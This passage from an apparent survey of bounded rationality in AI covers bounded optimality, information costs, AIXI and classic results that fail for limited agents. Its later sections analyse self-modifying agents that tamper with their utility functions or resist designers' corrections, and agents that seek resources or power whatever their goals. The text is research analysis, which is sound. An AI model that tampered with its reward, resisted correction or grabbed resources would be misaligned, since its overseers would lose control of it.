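Calculative rationality is the weakest standard in practice. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started to think, so a chess program that finds an excellent move after losing on time qualifies. The standard had a purpose in early AI research. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought it important to establish what programs could do in principle before worrying about speed. Researchers could then speed up a correct design. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such designs are often bad starting points, though they admit they cannot prove it.

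In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed metalevel rationality, which he called "type II rationality" and defined as maximising expected utility while taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. In chess, a type II agent examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit. But to choose those positions, it has to deliberate about how to deliberate, which starts a regress.

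Bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the choice to an earlier stage. A designer cannot choose each of an agent's actions or thoughts, but she can choose its program. Let V be expected utility, averaged over a set E of environments that the agent may face. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality then differ in the set over which they maximise:

perfectly rational policy = argmax of V(f, E) over all policies f

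bounded-optimal program = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l that run on machine M

Some program always meets the second definition, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Philosophers have similarly moved from judging single acts to judging general rules in ethics. Russell and Subramanian mention Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing a procedure for admitting PhD students. Dennett concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and Russell and Subramanian expect the same of the best programs.

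### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

The main application is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is a sequence of decision procedures. At the deadline, the machine takes the action returned by the best procedure that has finished.

A small example has three procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A procedure's quality is the expected reward of the action it recommends. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

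If the machine runs all three in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and the machine has only the first answer. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, and the machine has the second answer. When run last, the third procedure never finishes in time. The sequence is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the third procedure takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, although it gives the best answers.

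Russell and Subramanian identify a program that runs the first procedure and then the second as bounded-optimal. Running the second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, because quality in this example is exactly proportional to run time. So there can be several bounded-optimal programs.

The example also separates the four standards:

- A perfectly rational agent immediately takes the best action. If that is the action the third procedure recommends, it gets 0.70.
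- A calculatively rational agent may run the third procedure every time, which gets 0.21.
- A metalevel-rational agent gets 0.25 if it can choose what to compute in no time. If choosing takes a second, the best it can get is 0.20.
- A bounded-optimal agent gets 0.25, because its designer made the choice beforehand.

Sequences help only because the deadline is uncertain. With a known deadline, the best program runs only the best procedure that can finish in time. A machine given every deadline in advance would average 0.37.

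Russell and Subramanian also simulated the mail sorter with 40 neural networks, assuming that slower networks read addresses more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Forty networks allow about 1.1 trillion sequences in order of quality, but the general method for finding the best one needs only roughly 1.3 million steps.

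### The choice of environments and machine

Whether a program is bounded optimal depends on the set E. If E is the workshop's usual mix of broken machines, the best program takes a second reading only after a "B" and scores 0.76. If E contains only the machine on the bench, which has fault B, the best program is "repair for fault B", which scores 1.00 without any diagnosis. For any single problem, some program already contains the answer, so bounded optimality makes sense only for a set of problems that the designer cannot answer in advance.

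A designer of mail sorters can defend her choice of E by counting letters. This defence is much weaker for a general assistant, because nobody knows what people will ask it to do.

The best program also depends on the machine, and a small change to the machine can make a different program best. In the example with three procedures, if the machine were a little over 20 percent faster, running the third procedure alone would be better than running the first and then the second.

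This sensitivity is one reason why Russell and Subramanian introduced a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They feared that the strict standard would allow few general results, and they took the remedy from the theory of algorithms. Computer scientists regard it as progress when the time to sort n items falls from about n² to n log n steps, but they usually ignore improvements by a constant factor. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal, in the average-case version, if there is a constant k such that, for every program l′,

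V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

where kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times the memory. In the worst-case version, l need only win in sufficiently complex environments, and its lowest score at each level of complexity replaces the average.

A program that runs only the third procedure meets the average-case definition with k = 1.1. On a machine 10 percent faster, it finishes after 6.4 seconds and its answer is worth slightly more than 0.25. A program that runs only the first procedure does not meet the definition for any k, because its answers are never worth more than 0.2. The looser standard thus distinguishes a good design that needs slightly better hardware from one that would fall short on any hardware.

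It also lets a designer build a program without knowing how deadlines are distributed. The program first runs whatever would be best for a deadline of one second, then for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures, it does nothing at first, then runs the first procedure twice and then the third. On a machine four times faster, the program's answer at every moment is at least as good as the one the bounded-optimal sequence would have on the original machine.

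But on the original machine this program has a value of only 0.16, because the wasted runs delay the third procedure until after 10 seconds. Asymptotic optimality is useful to a theorist who wants results that still apply when computers change, but it guarantees much less to a designer who cannot replace her computer. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

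### Finding the program

A more basic objection to bounded optimality is that nobody may be able to find the best program. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, gives the example of playing speed chess against a program whose code you know. You have enough information to work out how to maximise your chance of winning, but not enough time. Bounded optimality doesn't require the player to do this calculation, but it does require the designer to find the program that plays best on a given computer, which may be just as hard.

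If the agent is its own designer, the regress returns. Tash discusses an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a gambler bets on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. The procedure for deciding whether to guess or multiply seems more complicated than either. It also has to ignore the answer multiplying would give, although that answer follows from what she already knows, and someone has to choose what the procedure ignores.

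Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer. The agent is just an algorithm that runs at a certain speed. The designer judges it rational if it does better than the other algorithms she could have chosen, and the time she takes to judge does not count against the agent. Nobody can apply this standard to themselves, so to judge whether the designer used her own time well, one has to treat her as an agent and evaluate her from outside.

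One part of a program can act as designer for another part, and an economist can act as designer when she analyses other people's choices.

This view answers the charge that bounded optimality is incoherent, because a program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody knows it, just as a chess position can be a win for White. The view does not help the designer find that program, and it leaves open who ultimately judges whether she chose well. Tash accepts both points and thinks they limit any claim that a particular design is the rational one.

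A more practical approach is to look for good programs in a restricted class. Russell and Subramanian prove a guarantee for programs built from procedures that a learning algorithm has found from examples. If each procedure is within ε of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within ε′ of the true value, the resulting program falls short of the best program by at most ε + 2ε′. The guarantee covers only programs that run such procedures in sequence, and it assumes that the designer knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines.

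### A price on information

A second family of theories keeps expected utility but subtracts a penalty for thinking. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that meets a predator. The predator would probably eat the antelope before it had considered every direction of escape.

They describe deliberation as a change in probabilities. Before thinking, the agent would choose option x with probability p₀(x), its prior. After thinking, it chooses x with probability p(x). They derive the cost of narrowing down the possibilities from three assumptions:

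1. The cost of arriving at a possibility depends only on how probable it was.
2. Less probable possibilities cost more.
3. Arriving in two stages costs the same as arriving in one.

Probabilities multiply over successive stages while costs add, so the cost has to be a logarithm, −(1/β) log p. Singling out one of four equally likely options therefore costs twice as much as singling out one of two. The number β converts information into units of utility, and a high β means that thinking is cheap. The agent chooses its new probabilities to maximise

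Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ p₀(x)]

where the first sum is expected utility and the second is the information cost. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the prior is uniform, this becomes the logit rule, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out. Economists have long used that rule to model noisy choices.

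Suppose the agent with the broken machine is choosing between two plans. Repairing for fault A immediately is worth 0.60, and taking one reading and acting on it is worth 0.75. Each plan has a prior probability of one half.

| β | Probability of taking the reading | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.681 | 0.003 | 0.678 |
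| 5 | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.013 | 0.689 |

At β = 0, the agent follows its prior. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes perfectly rational and always takes the reading. It needs a β of about 20 to take the reading 95 percent of the time, because the two plans are close in value. If its prior is to repair at once nine times out of ten, it takes the reading with probability only 0.19 at β = 5.

The theory explains in one formula why a limited agent makes more mistakes when the options are nearly equal and falls back on habit when it has little time. Its weakness is that the information cost depends on how far the probabilities move, not on how much work it takes to move them. Going from a probability of one half to certainty about whether a number is prime has an information cost of 0.69 ÷ β, whether the number has three digits or three hundred. One could choose a lower β for longer numbers,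 and Ortega and Braun allow different conversion factors for different physical systems. But choosing β this way would assume how hard the problem is instead of deriving it.

### Charging for computation in a game

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) count the computation itself against the agent's payoff. They begin with a bet. You receive a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining pays $1.

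Under classical theory, an agent should work out the answer, however long the number is. But if the computation costs more than $1, the agent does better to play safe. Guessing is better than playing safe only if the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure of the guess.

Halpern and Pass suggest that most people would play safe once n is large enough. They do not mention that, beyond about 2,900 binary digits, primes are rare enough that always answering "composite" earns more on average than the $1 for playing safe, and a program can do this without any arithmetic. An earlier version of the work, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), points to another option that takes little computation. Some primality tests use random choices, run much faster than the methods that are always right, and have only a small probability of error.

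In the general theory, each player chooses a program, called a machine, rather than a strategy. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, which can represent running time, memory, program length or a combination of these. A player's utility depends on all the players' private information, their actions and the complexity of their machines. The theory can therefore represent a player who cares only that its program runs faster than a rival's.

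A player's utility does not account for the effort of finding the best machine. Halpern and Pass defend this omission for players with enough experience to know how every machine behaves, which is a strong assumption. Bounded optimality also omits this effort, but it leaves the search to Tash's designer instead of to experience.

When several agents interact, it may be impossible for all of them to meet this standard at once. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose we deduct 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using a program that randomises. Randomising is never a best reply, because against any opponent some fixed move does at least as well before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them would do better with another move. So no pair of programs is an equilibrium, in which each player's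 program is a best reply to the other's. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria do exist under some natural conditions, for example if there is no extra deduction for randomising.

### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

A common objection to theories that penalise thinking is that a suitable penalty can make any behaviour optimal. On the broken machine, repairing for fault B at once scores only 0.40. If running any other program carries a penalty of 0.40, the best of them scores 0.36 after the penalty, so repairing for fault B at once becomes the rational choice even though it is the worst repair.

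Halpern and Pass use a trick of this kind themselves. Game theorists often accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Adding a cost slightly above ε for switching makes the equilibrium exact. Halpern and Pass find this reasonable when one program is freely available, say on a web page, and any other would take work to write. They also acknowledge that their framework restricts behaviour only when combined with specific assumptions about costs.

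The information-theoretic version is just as flexible for a single choice. If β can be negative, some value of it fits any probability strictly between 0 and 1 when the two options differ in value. The theory becomes testable when the same β has to fit several choices. An agent that takes the first reading 68 percent of the time has a β of about 5. If it keeps that β and is indifferent between the repairs before thinking, it should repair for fault A 97 percent of the time after a reading of "A". A much lower percentage would count against the theory.

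Psychologists need such tests most, because they cannot look up the resources a mind's computations use, as they could for a machine. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the standard to people and call this resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies the problem that some part of the mind solves and the algorithms that the brain could plausibly run. She then works out which algorithm best balances accuracy and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions do not match people's behavior, she revises her assumptions about the mind's resources.

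One of their applications is anchoring. People who estimate an unknown quantity from a given starting number tend to adjust too little. Suppose the starting number is 16 units off, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of each adjustment is equivalent to 1.5 units of error. Successive adjustments remove 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, so the best policy is to stop after three, with an error of 2. If time pressure doubles the effort's equivalent to 3 units, the best policy is to stop after two, with an error of 4. The bias then results from using limited time well, and the account predicts that hurry makes it worse.

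That prediction distinguishes the account from an explanation invented afterwards. An analyst who picks a cost to justify a bias already observed has explained nothing. Fixing the cost from one experiment and using it to predict the next produces a claim that can be tested. The objection is therefore valid against many individual explanations, but it does not refute the approach. It is weaker for AI systems, because their designers can measure running time, memory and price directly.

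### The ideal learner and its limited version

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality both start from a chosen set of environments. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, tries to remove this choice by including every computable environment. The result is AIXI, a model of an agent that is outside its environment.

AIXI treats a world as a program q that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). A world that takes 10 bits to describe thus counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weight of a sequence of observations x, given actions a, is

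ξ(x | a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that return x when given a

At each step, AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward under ξ over the rest of its life. It finds this action by backward induction, as an ideal agent in a POMDP does, but uses whole histories in place of beliefs about states.

Hutter shows that AIXI would learn quickly, measured by the amount of experience it needs. If the shortest description of the true world is K bits long, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to less than about 0.69 × K plus a constant, however long it runs. This bound covers only the course of events that actually happens. AIXI's predictions about actions it never tries may stay wrong, so the bound does not guarantee that it ends up acting like an agent that knows the world. Hutter presented the optimality of AIXI's behaviour as a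 claim he expected to hold.

Jan Leike and Hutter weakened the claim in 2015. In one proposed sense, a policy is optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. They showed that every policy is optimal in this sense, because for each one there is a computable world that rewards exactly that policy. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of q, so choosing a language in effect means choosing the environments. In a badly chosen language, the shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from some fixed routine for ever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it brings some reward, and never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist.

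AIXI is also uncomputable, because no program can determine which of all possible programs will ever return the right observations. Hutter therefore constructed AIXItl. The idea, as described in his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is to run every program of at most l bits for at most t units of time per step and pick the best output. To compare outputs, AIXItl has each program estimate the reward it will achieve, and it considers only programs that it has proved never overestimate. It does at least as well as any agent within the same limits that passes this check.

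The time per step is on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about enough to store a 13-letter word, and t is a millionth of a second, each action takes around 40 million billion years.

AIXItl is not bounded optimal on any real machine, because it uses vastly more time than the agents it beats. It is somewhat like an asymptotically optimal program whose k is 2^l, and Russell and Subramanian ruled out a constant that large. AIXItl does show that acting well in an unknown computable world is difficult for lack of resources rather than impossible in principle, at least for agents whose merits can be proved.

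### Agents limited by work

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), one of the most recent proposals, measures agents by computational work. It criticizes AIXI both for ignoring the computation an agent uses and for leaving out the value of saved results. An ideal agent never needs to save the results of its thinking, because it has unlimited computation to redo it. For a limited agent, notes, tables and learned skills can be among its most valuable possessions.

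The central notion is grasp, the performance a system can reach with each amount of work. Comparisons of grasp must hold outside help fixed, because information can replace work. Finding a hidden 20-bit code by trying every possibility may take about a million tests, but a 10-bit hint reduces this to 1,024.

One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, and needs no more work to do so. This standard doesn't require assuming a particular deadline, but it leaves many systems unranked. The mail-sorting procedures reach qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Suppose a rival system reaches 0.4 in 2 seconds and never improves, so that neither system dominates the other. If the deadline is uniform over 10 seconds, the rival is better, with an expected quality of 0.32 compared with 0.25 for the original. If the machine always has at least 7 seconds,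 the original is better, with 0.7 compared with 0.4, so a designer choosing between them still needs to know the deadlines.

For systems that answer partly at random, such as language models, Sunehag adds a required probability of success. If one version of a model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 40 percent, the first needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of solving it and the second needs 5. Both can solve the problem, but the first needs more than four times as much work to do so reliably.

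The framework also counts the work of acquiring a capability. Suppose the workshop could build a table for looking up which fault an error log indicates. The agent would then score 1.00 on each machine instead of 0.76. If building the table lowers the total score by 12, the gain of 0.24 per machine makes up for it after 50 machines. An agent that weighed deliberation against benefit for each machine separately would never build the table, because no single repair gains enough to justify the work. This supports Russell and Subramanian in judging whole programs over an agent's life rather than one decision at a time.

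Sunehag does not claim to remove the arbitrary choices. One still has to choose a reference machine for measuring the length of descriptions and a boundary that determines whose work counts. Changing the reference machine changes the lengths by at most a constant, though the constant may be large. The boundary can matter more, as it does when deciding whether a language model in a tool-calling loop is an agent. The prompts that the surrounding program writes count as outside help if the boundary encloses only the model, but as the system's own work if it also encloses the program.

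A search described by Sunehag partly answers the objection that the best program may be impossible to find. It tests every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of tasks. Some routines never stop, so the search runs each one in alternation with a slow method that is certain to succeed. It keeps the routine with the least total work. That routine cannot do worse on those tasks than the slow method alone, because using the slow method alone is one of the candidates. For routines of up to 20 bits, the search must test about two million candidates, and the winner may save no work on any task outside the set.

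## Results about ideal agents that fail for limited ones

Each of the five results below relies on a premise that can fail when an agent has limited time, memory or foresight. The results are about ideal agents, but they are so familiar that people apply them to intelligent agents in general.

### Free information never hurts

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

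The proof is easy to follow on the broken machine. Suppose that readings are free. An agent that reads first can pick the better repair for each reading, and succeeds with probability 0.80. An agent that doesn't must make the same repair whatever the reading would have been, and succeeds with probability 0.60 at most. Choosing separately can't be worse, because the agent could still make the same choice each time. In general, if f(j, k) is the contribution of action j when the observation is k, then

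Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the agent observes.

Good added the condition that the cost of the observation is negligible. He also counted looking through one's own records as an observation, so the theorem implies that an agent should use everything it already knows, which an agent with a long memory and little time can't do.

Suppose the agent gets a free reading before step 1, and its program processes every observation before acting. If this takes three steps, the agent never repairs the machine, and its score falls from 0.60 to 0. It would do better to ignore the reading, but either the designer has to program it to do so or the agent has to spend time deciding what to ignore.

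The theorem still holds, because it covers only free information, and information that takes time to process isn't free. But hardly any information is free for limited agents, so the theorem rarely applies to them.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. This assumption can fail even when processing takes no time. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that it will get the update backwards and make the wrong repair for the reading. After a free reading, it then expects to succeed with probability 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. If q is more than one third, this is below 0.60 and the agent should refuse the reading. Neth stresses that this holds even if the agent would in fact have updated correctly, because the decision depends on how it expects to update. An agent that only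 approximates Bayes' rule has good reason to doubt that it will update correctly.

Agents that can stop early can also reach opposite conclusions when the same evidence is available to them. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), agents process a certain number of signals and disregard the rest. Suppose the early signals favour one answer and the later ones favour the opposite answer more strongly. An agent that leaned towards the first answer becomes confident and stops, while one that leaned the other way carries on and ends up believing the opposite.

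An agent also needs a quick way to tell which observations to skip. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves an upper limit on the value of an observation. If a wrong decision loses at most L, and the observation gives I units of information about whatever determines the loss, its value is at most L × √(I ÷ 2). The first reading of the broken machine gives about 0.19 units, so it can't be worth more than about 0.3 (its actual value is 0.20). If waiting for it would lower the score by 0.4, the agent can skip it without comparing any repairs. The limit can't show that an observation is worth making. After an "A", for example, another reading still gives about 0.1 units of information but is worth nothing.

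Good's theorem has exceptions that don't depend on limited resources. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it.

### The best policy takes the best action at every step

For an ideal agent, following the best policy is equivalent to taking the best action in every situation it reaches. If a policy took an inferior action in one of them, changing only that action would give a better policy. Solving a POMDP backwards from the last step depends on this equivalence.

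The argument assumes that the improved policy is available. A limited agent's policy comes from a program, and changing what the program does in one situation can use up time or memory that it needs in another.

Suppose the workshop repairs two models of machine equally often. A table for looking up the fault from the error log raises the agent's score on a model from 0.76 to 1.00, but the agent has memory for only one table. The best program stores the table for one model and takes readings on the other, for an average score of 0.88. It takes an inferior action on every machine of the second model. A program that takes the better action on those machines would also fit in memory, but it would have no room for the first model's table.

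The gap between an ideal agent and a limited one can be much larger. Suppose a program sees a scrambled version of a string of 100 random digits and has to say how many 7s the original contained. The scrambling is one-to-one, so there is always a correct answer, but reversing it would take far too long. An ideal agent is always right, while the best a limited program can do is answer "10" nearly every time, which is right for about 13 percent of strings. For a string with fourteen 7s, the best action is to answer "14". One could add that answer to the program, but the program can store answers for only a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

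Computation can also change the situation directly. If a processor is close to overheating, an agent may do better to act on a rough guess than to finish a calculation that would be worthwhile if the processor were cooler. The agent's best next action then depends on how much it has already computed as well as on the outside world.

A theorist can restore the principle by counting each computation as an action, but that brings back the metalevel problem. Otherwise, there may be no answer to whether a limited agent's action was rational, which is why bounded optimality is defined as a property of whole programs.

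### Defection in a game of known length

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose they play 100 rounds and know this in advance. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. In every equilibrium, ideal players defect in every round and get 100 points each, although they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

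The argument assumes that the players can count the rounds. Suppose instead that each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for ever, needs only two states.

When two grim triggers meet, neither player can gain by switching to another automaton with fewer than 100 states:

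1. Once a player defects, it gets at most 1 point in each later round. If it first defects in round 99, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 points from the last two rounds, the same as it would have got by cooperating. Defecting earlier is worse.
2. Only a first defection in round 100 pays, and it gains 2 points.
3. Until then the opponent cooperates every time, so the automaton receives the same input in every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperative moves for the rest of the game.
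4. To cooperate 99 times and then defect, it therefore needs 100 different states.

Cooperation in every round is thus an equilibrium when both players have at most 99 states. Defection in every round is also an equilibrium, because neither player has a reason to change. The cooperative equilibrium is fragile, since a player with 100 states could wait until round 100 to defect.

Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that players can come close to full cooperation in long games even when they have many more states than there are rounds. Roughly, they use up their spare memory on a complicated pattern of moves, leaving too little to count the rounds. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that near-cooperation is possible in equilibrium if the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, but that with exponentially many states defection is again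 the only equilibrium.

Any ordinary computer has enough memory to exceed this boundary in a 100-round game. A memory of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states, enough to record every move the opponent makes, so a shortage of memory won't make two real programs cooperate. A penalty for using memory could still make them cooperate. Halpern and Pass define games in which computation lowers a player's score, and in these games a player does better without a counter if the penalty for it exceeds the 2 points it gains.

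### The option to modify oneself

An agent that can rewrite its own program might damage itself or replace its goal with an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an ideal agent would do this. In the paper's model, each action both affects the world and selects the policy that will choose the next action. The paper compares three ways an agent could evaluate the future.

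- A hedonistic agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have at the time. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens.
- An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may wreck its own program by accident.
- A realistic agent predicts what its modified self would do and judges the result by its present utility function. The realistic chess program leaves its utility alone, because its later self would stop trying to win.

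*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) described an ideal agent that doesn't change its utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will act just as well in the situations it reaches. The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the world's responses depend on self-modification.

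"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's present utility function. If the designers want to correct a mistake in that function, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist.

A limited agent violates the premise of exact optimality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows four kinds of error. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so its total discounted utility is at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The paper examines how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, with discounting restarted at that step. In the last row of the table, γ* is the correct discount factor and k is the number of steps after which the agent's own discounting has halved a reward.

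| The agent's limit | Largest loss from step t onwards | Example out of a possible 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice at the start may be ε short of the best | The smaller of ε ÷ γ^(t−1) and 1 ÷ (1 − γ) | ε = 1, γ = 0.99: 1 at step 1, 10 at step 230, 100 from step 460 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) | ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99: 2 |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2 ÷ (1 − γ) − 2 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99: 99.5 |
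| It discounts too heavily | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1) ÷ (1 − γ*) | γ = 0.9, γ* = 0.99: 87 |

Only the loss in the top row grows with time, and it grows exponentially. For example, suppose that at each step an agent can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. It follows a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. The first 459 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action. At step 1, rewards after step 459 are discounted so heavily that the whole plan falls less than 1 point short of the best, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 may accept it. From step 460 on, the agent earns nothing and loses all the value that was still available.

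The possible loss grows faster with heavier discounting. It grows tenfold about every 229 steps with γ = 0.99 and about every 22 steps with γ = 0.9. This matters for agents that discount only to make planning easier, because their designers still care about the later steps.

The agents in the other three rows optimise perfectly given what they believe and want, so they never choose a successor that looks worse to them. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification is less dangerous for these agents. This is true in that the loss doesn't grow, but a constant loss can still be very large. In one of their examples, the agent gets 1 point per step until its first failure and nothing afterwards. One action never causes a failure and the other causes one with probability 0.02, but the agent believes the probability is 0.01 for both. It may therefore always take the risky action, which loses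 about 66 of the 100 points it would get from the safe one. The small error in its beliefs adds up because the agent can't undo a failure, as with a wrecked machine.

The exponential result also depends on which agent the self-modifying one is compared with. A policy can take account of how many steps have passed, so an agent with a single fixed policy could act well for 459 steps and badly afterwards without modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues find a contrast because they compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within ε of the best in every situation it could reach. Self-modification can remove that guarantee, because the agent's later policies need not meet the standard that the first one met.

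They also study only the worst case, and assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. They don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this. Their result shows that the guarantee Everitt and colleagues proved can fail for an agent that is only almost optimal.

### Why agents with different goals would seek resources

A long-standing argument in AI safety says that capable agents will try to acquire resources whatever their goals are, because resources help with almost anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this into theorems. Their model makes five assumptions:

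- The world consists of separate regions, and the agent acts in each of them.
- The agent's utility is the sum of a value for the final state of each region.
- Which actions are possible in a region depends on the resources the agent assigns to it.
- Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.
- The agent carries out the best of all feasible strategies.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region h, but it can gain resources there without permanently using any up. If these resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from h. The same holds if the agent cares a little about h but values the resources more.

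Their example is the Bit Universe, where each region contains bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region g, which contains three 0s, and doesn't care about the three bits in region h. If it uses only g, it can burn one bit to flip another, which gives it one 1. If it burns all three bits in h, it can flip all three bits in g and get three 1s.

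### What survives in a limited agent

A planner that looks one step ahead gains nothing by burning a bit, because that doesn't produce a 1. If burning lowers its score even slightly, the planner leaves h alone, just as the one-step planner never takes a reading of the broken machine. A two-step planner can tell that energy is useful, but not that it should come from h. The planner can flip at most one bit in g per step, so it still has bits to spare there, and burning one of those looks just as good. The advantage of using h appears only when the planner looks four steps ahead.

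An agent that doesn't know energy can flip bits won't seek energy at any depth. The theorem requires that a use for the resources exists, and an ideal agent finds every such use. A satisficing agent that accepts a single 1 can also leave h alone, but it isn't guaranteed to, because stripping h is satisfactory too. For a similar reason, Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing is safe.

Other limits make agents seek more resources. A shallow planner has to estimate the value of the situation where its search ends. If that estimate counts energy as valuable, the planner burns bits in h without foreseeing any use for the energy, and it may continue after there are no bits left to flip in g. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that limited agents might also seek two things that ideal agents have no use for: computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

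Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would begin to behave this way, but they are confident that a powerful enough approximation to an ideal agent would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. On this view, an agent's limits only delay the behaviour.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much such arguments can predict. He reports that the philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad doubted in 2024 that anyone had shown power-seeking to be a general tendency. He agrees that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption of separate regions. His own version allows any utility function over final outcomes and any finite sequence of choices and chance events. He asks what an agent with a randomly chosen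 utility function would probably do.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he proves that no measure of the relevant kind can rank all of an agent's options by power. When two options open up different outcomes, it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. In such cases the theory makes no prediction, even for an ideal agent.

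He thinks the prediction becomes stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the extreme case, an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent's utility function.

Greater capability can therefore restore the prediction in two ways, through better planning and through wider opportunities. An agent that plans better can see uses for resources that a shallow planner misses, so it can satisfy the premise of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem that limited agents violate. The gaps in Tarsney's ranking shrink only if the agent's opportunities grow as well. An agent that plans well but can choose only between two modest options may still be unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know its goal.

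Both routes also assume that a more capable agent comes closer to maximising expected utility. A common argument for this is that agents that don't maximise expected utility accept sure losses, so training weeds them out. Tarsney assumes such maximisation in his proofs but is sceptical of that argument. If he is right, an agent could become much more capable without these theorems applying to it.

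## Inferring an agent's world model and goal from its behaviour

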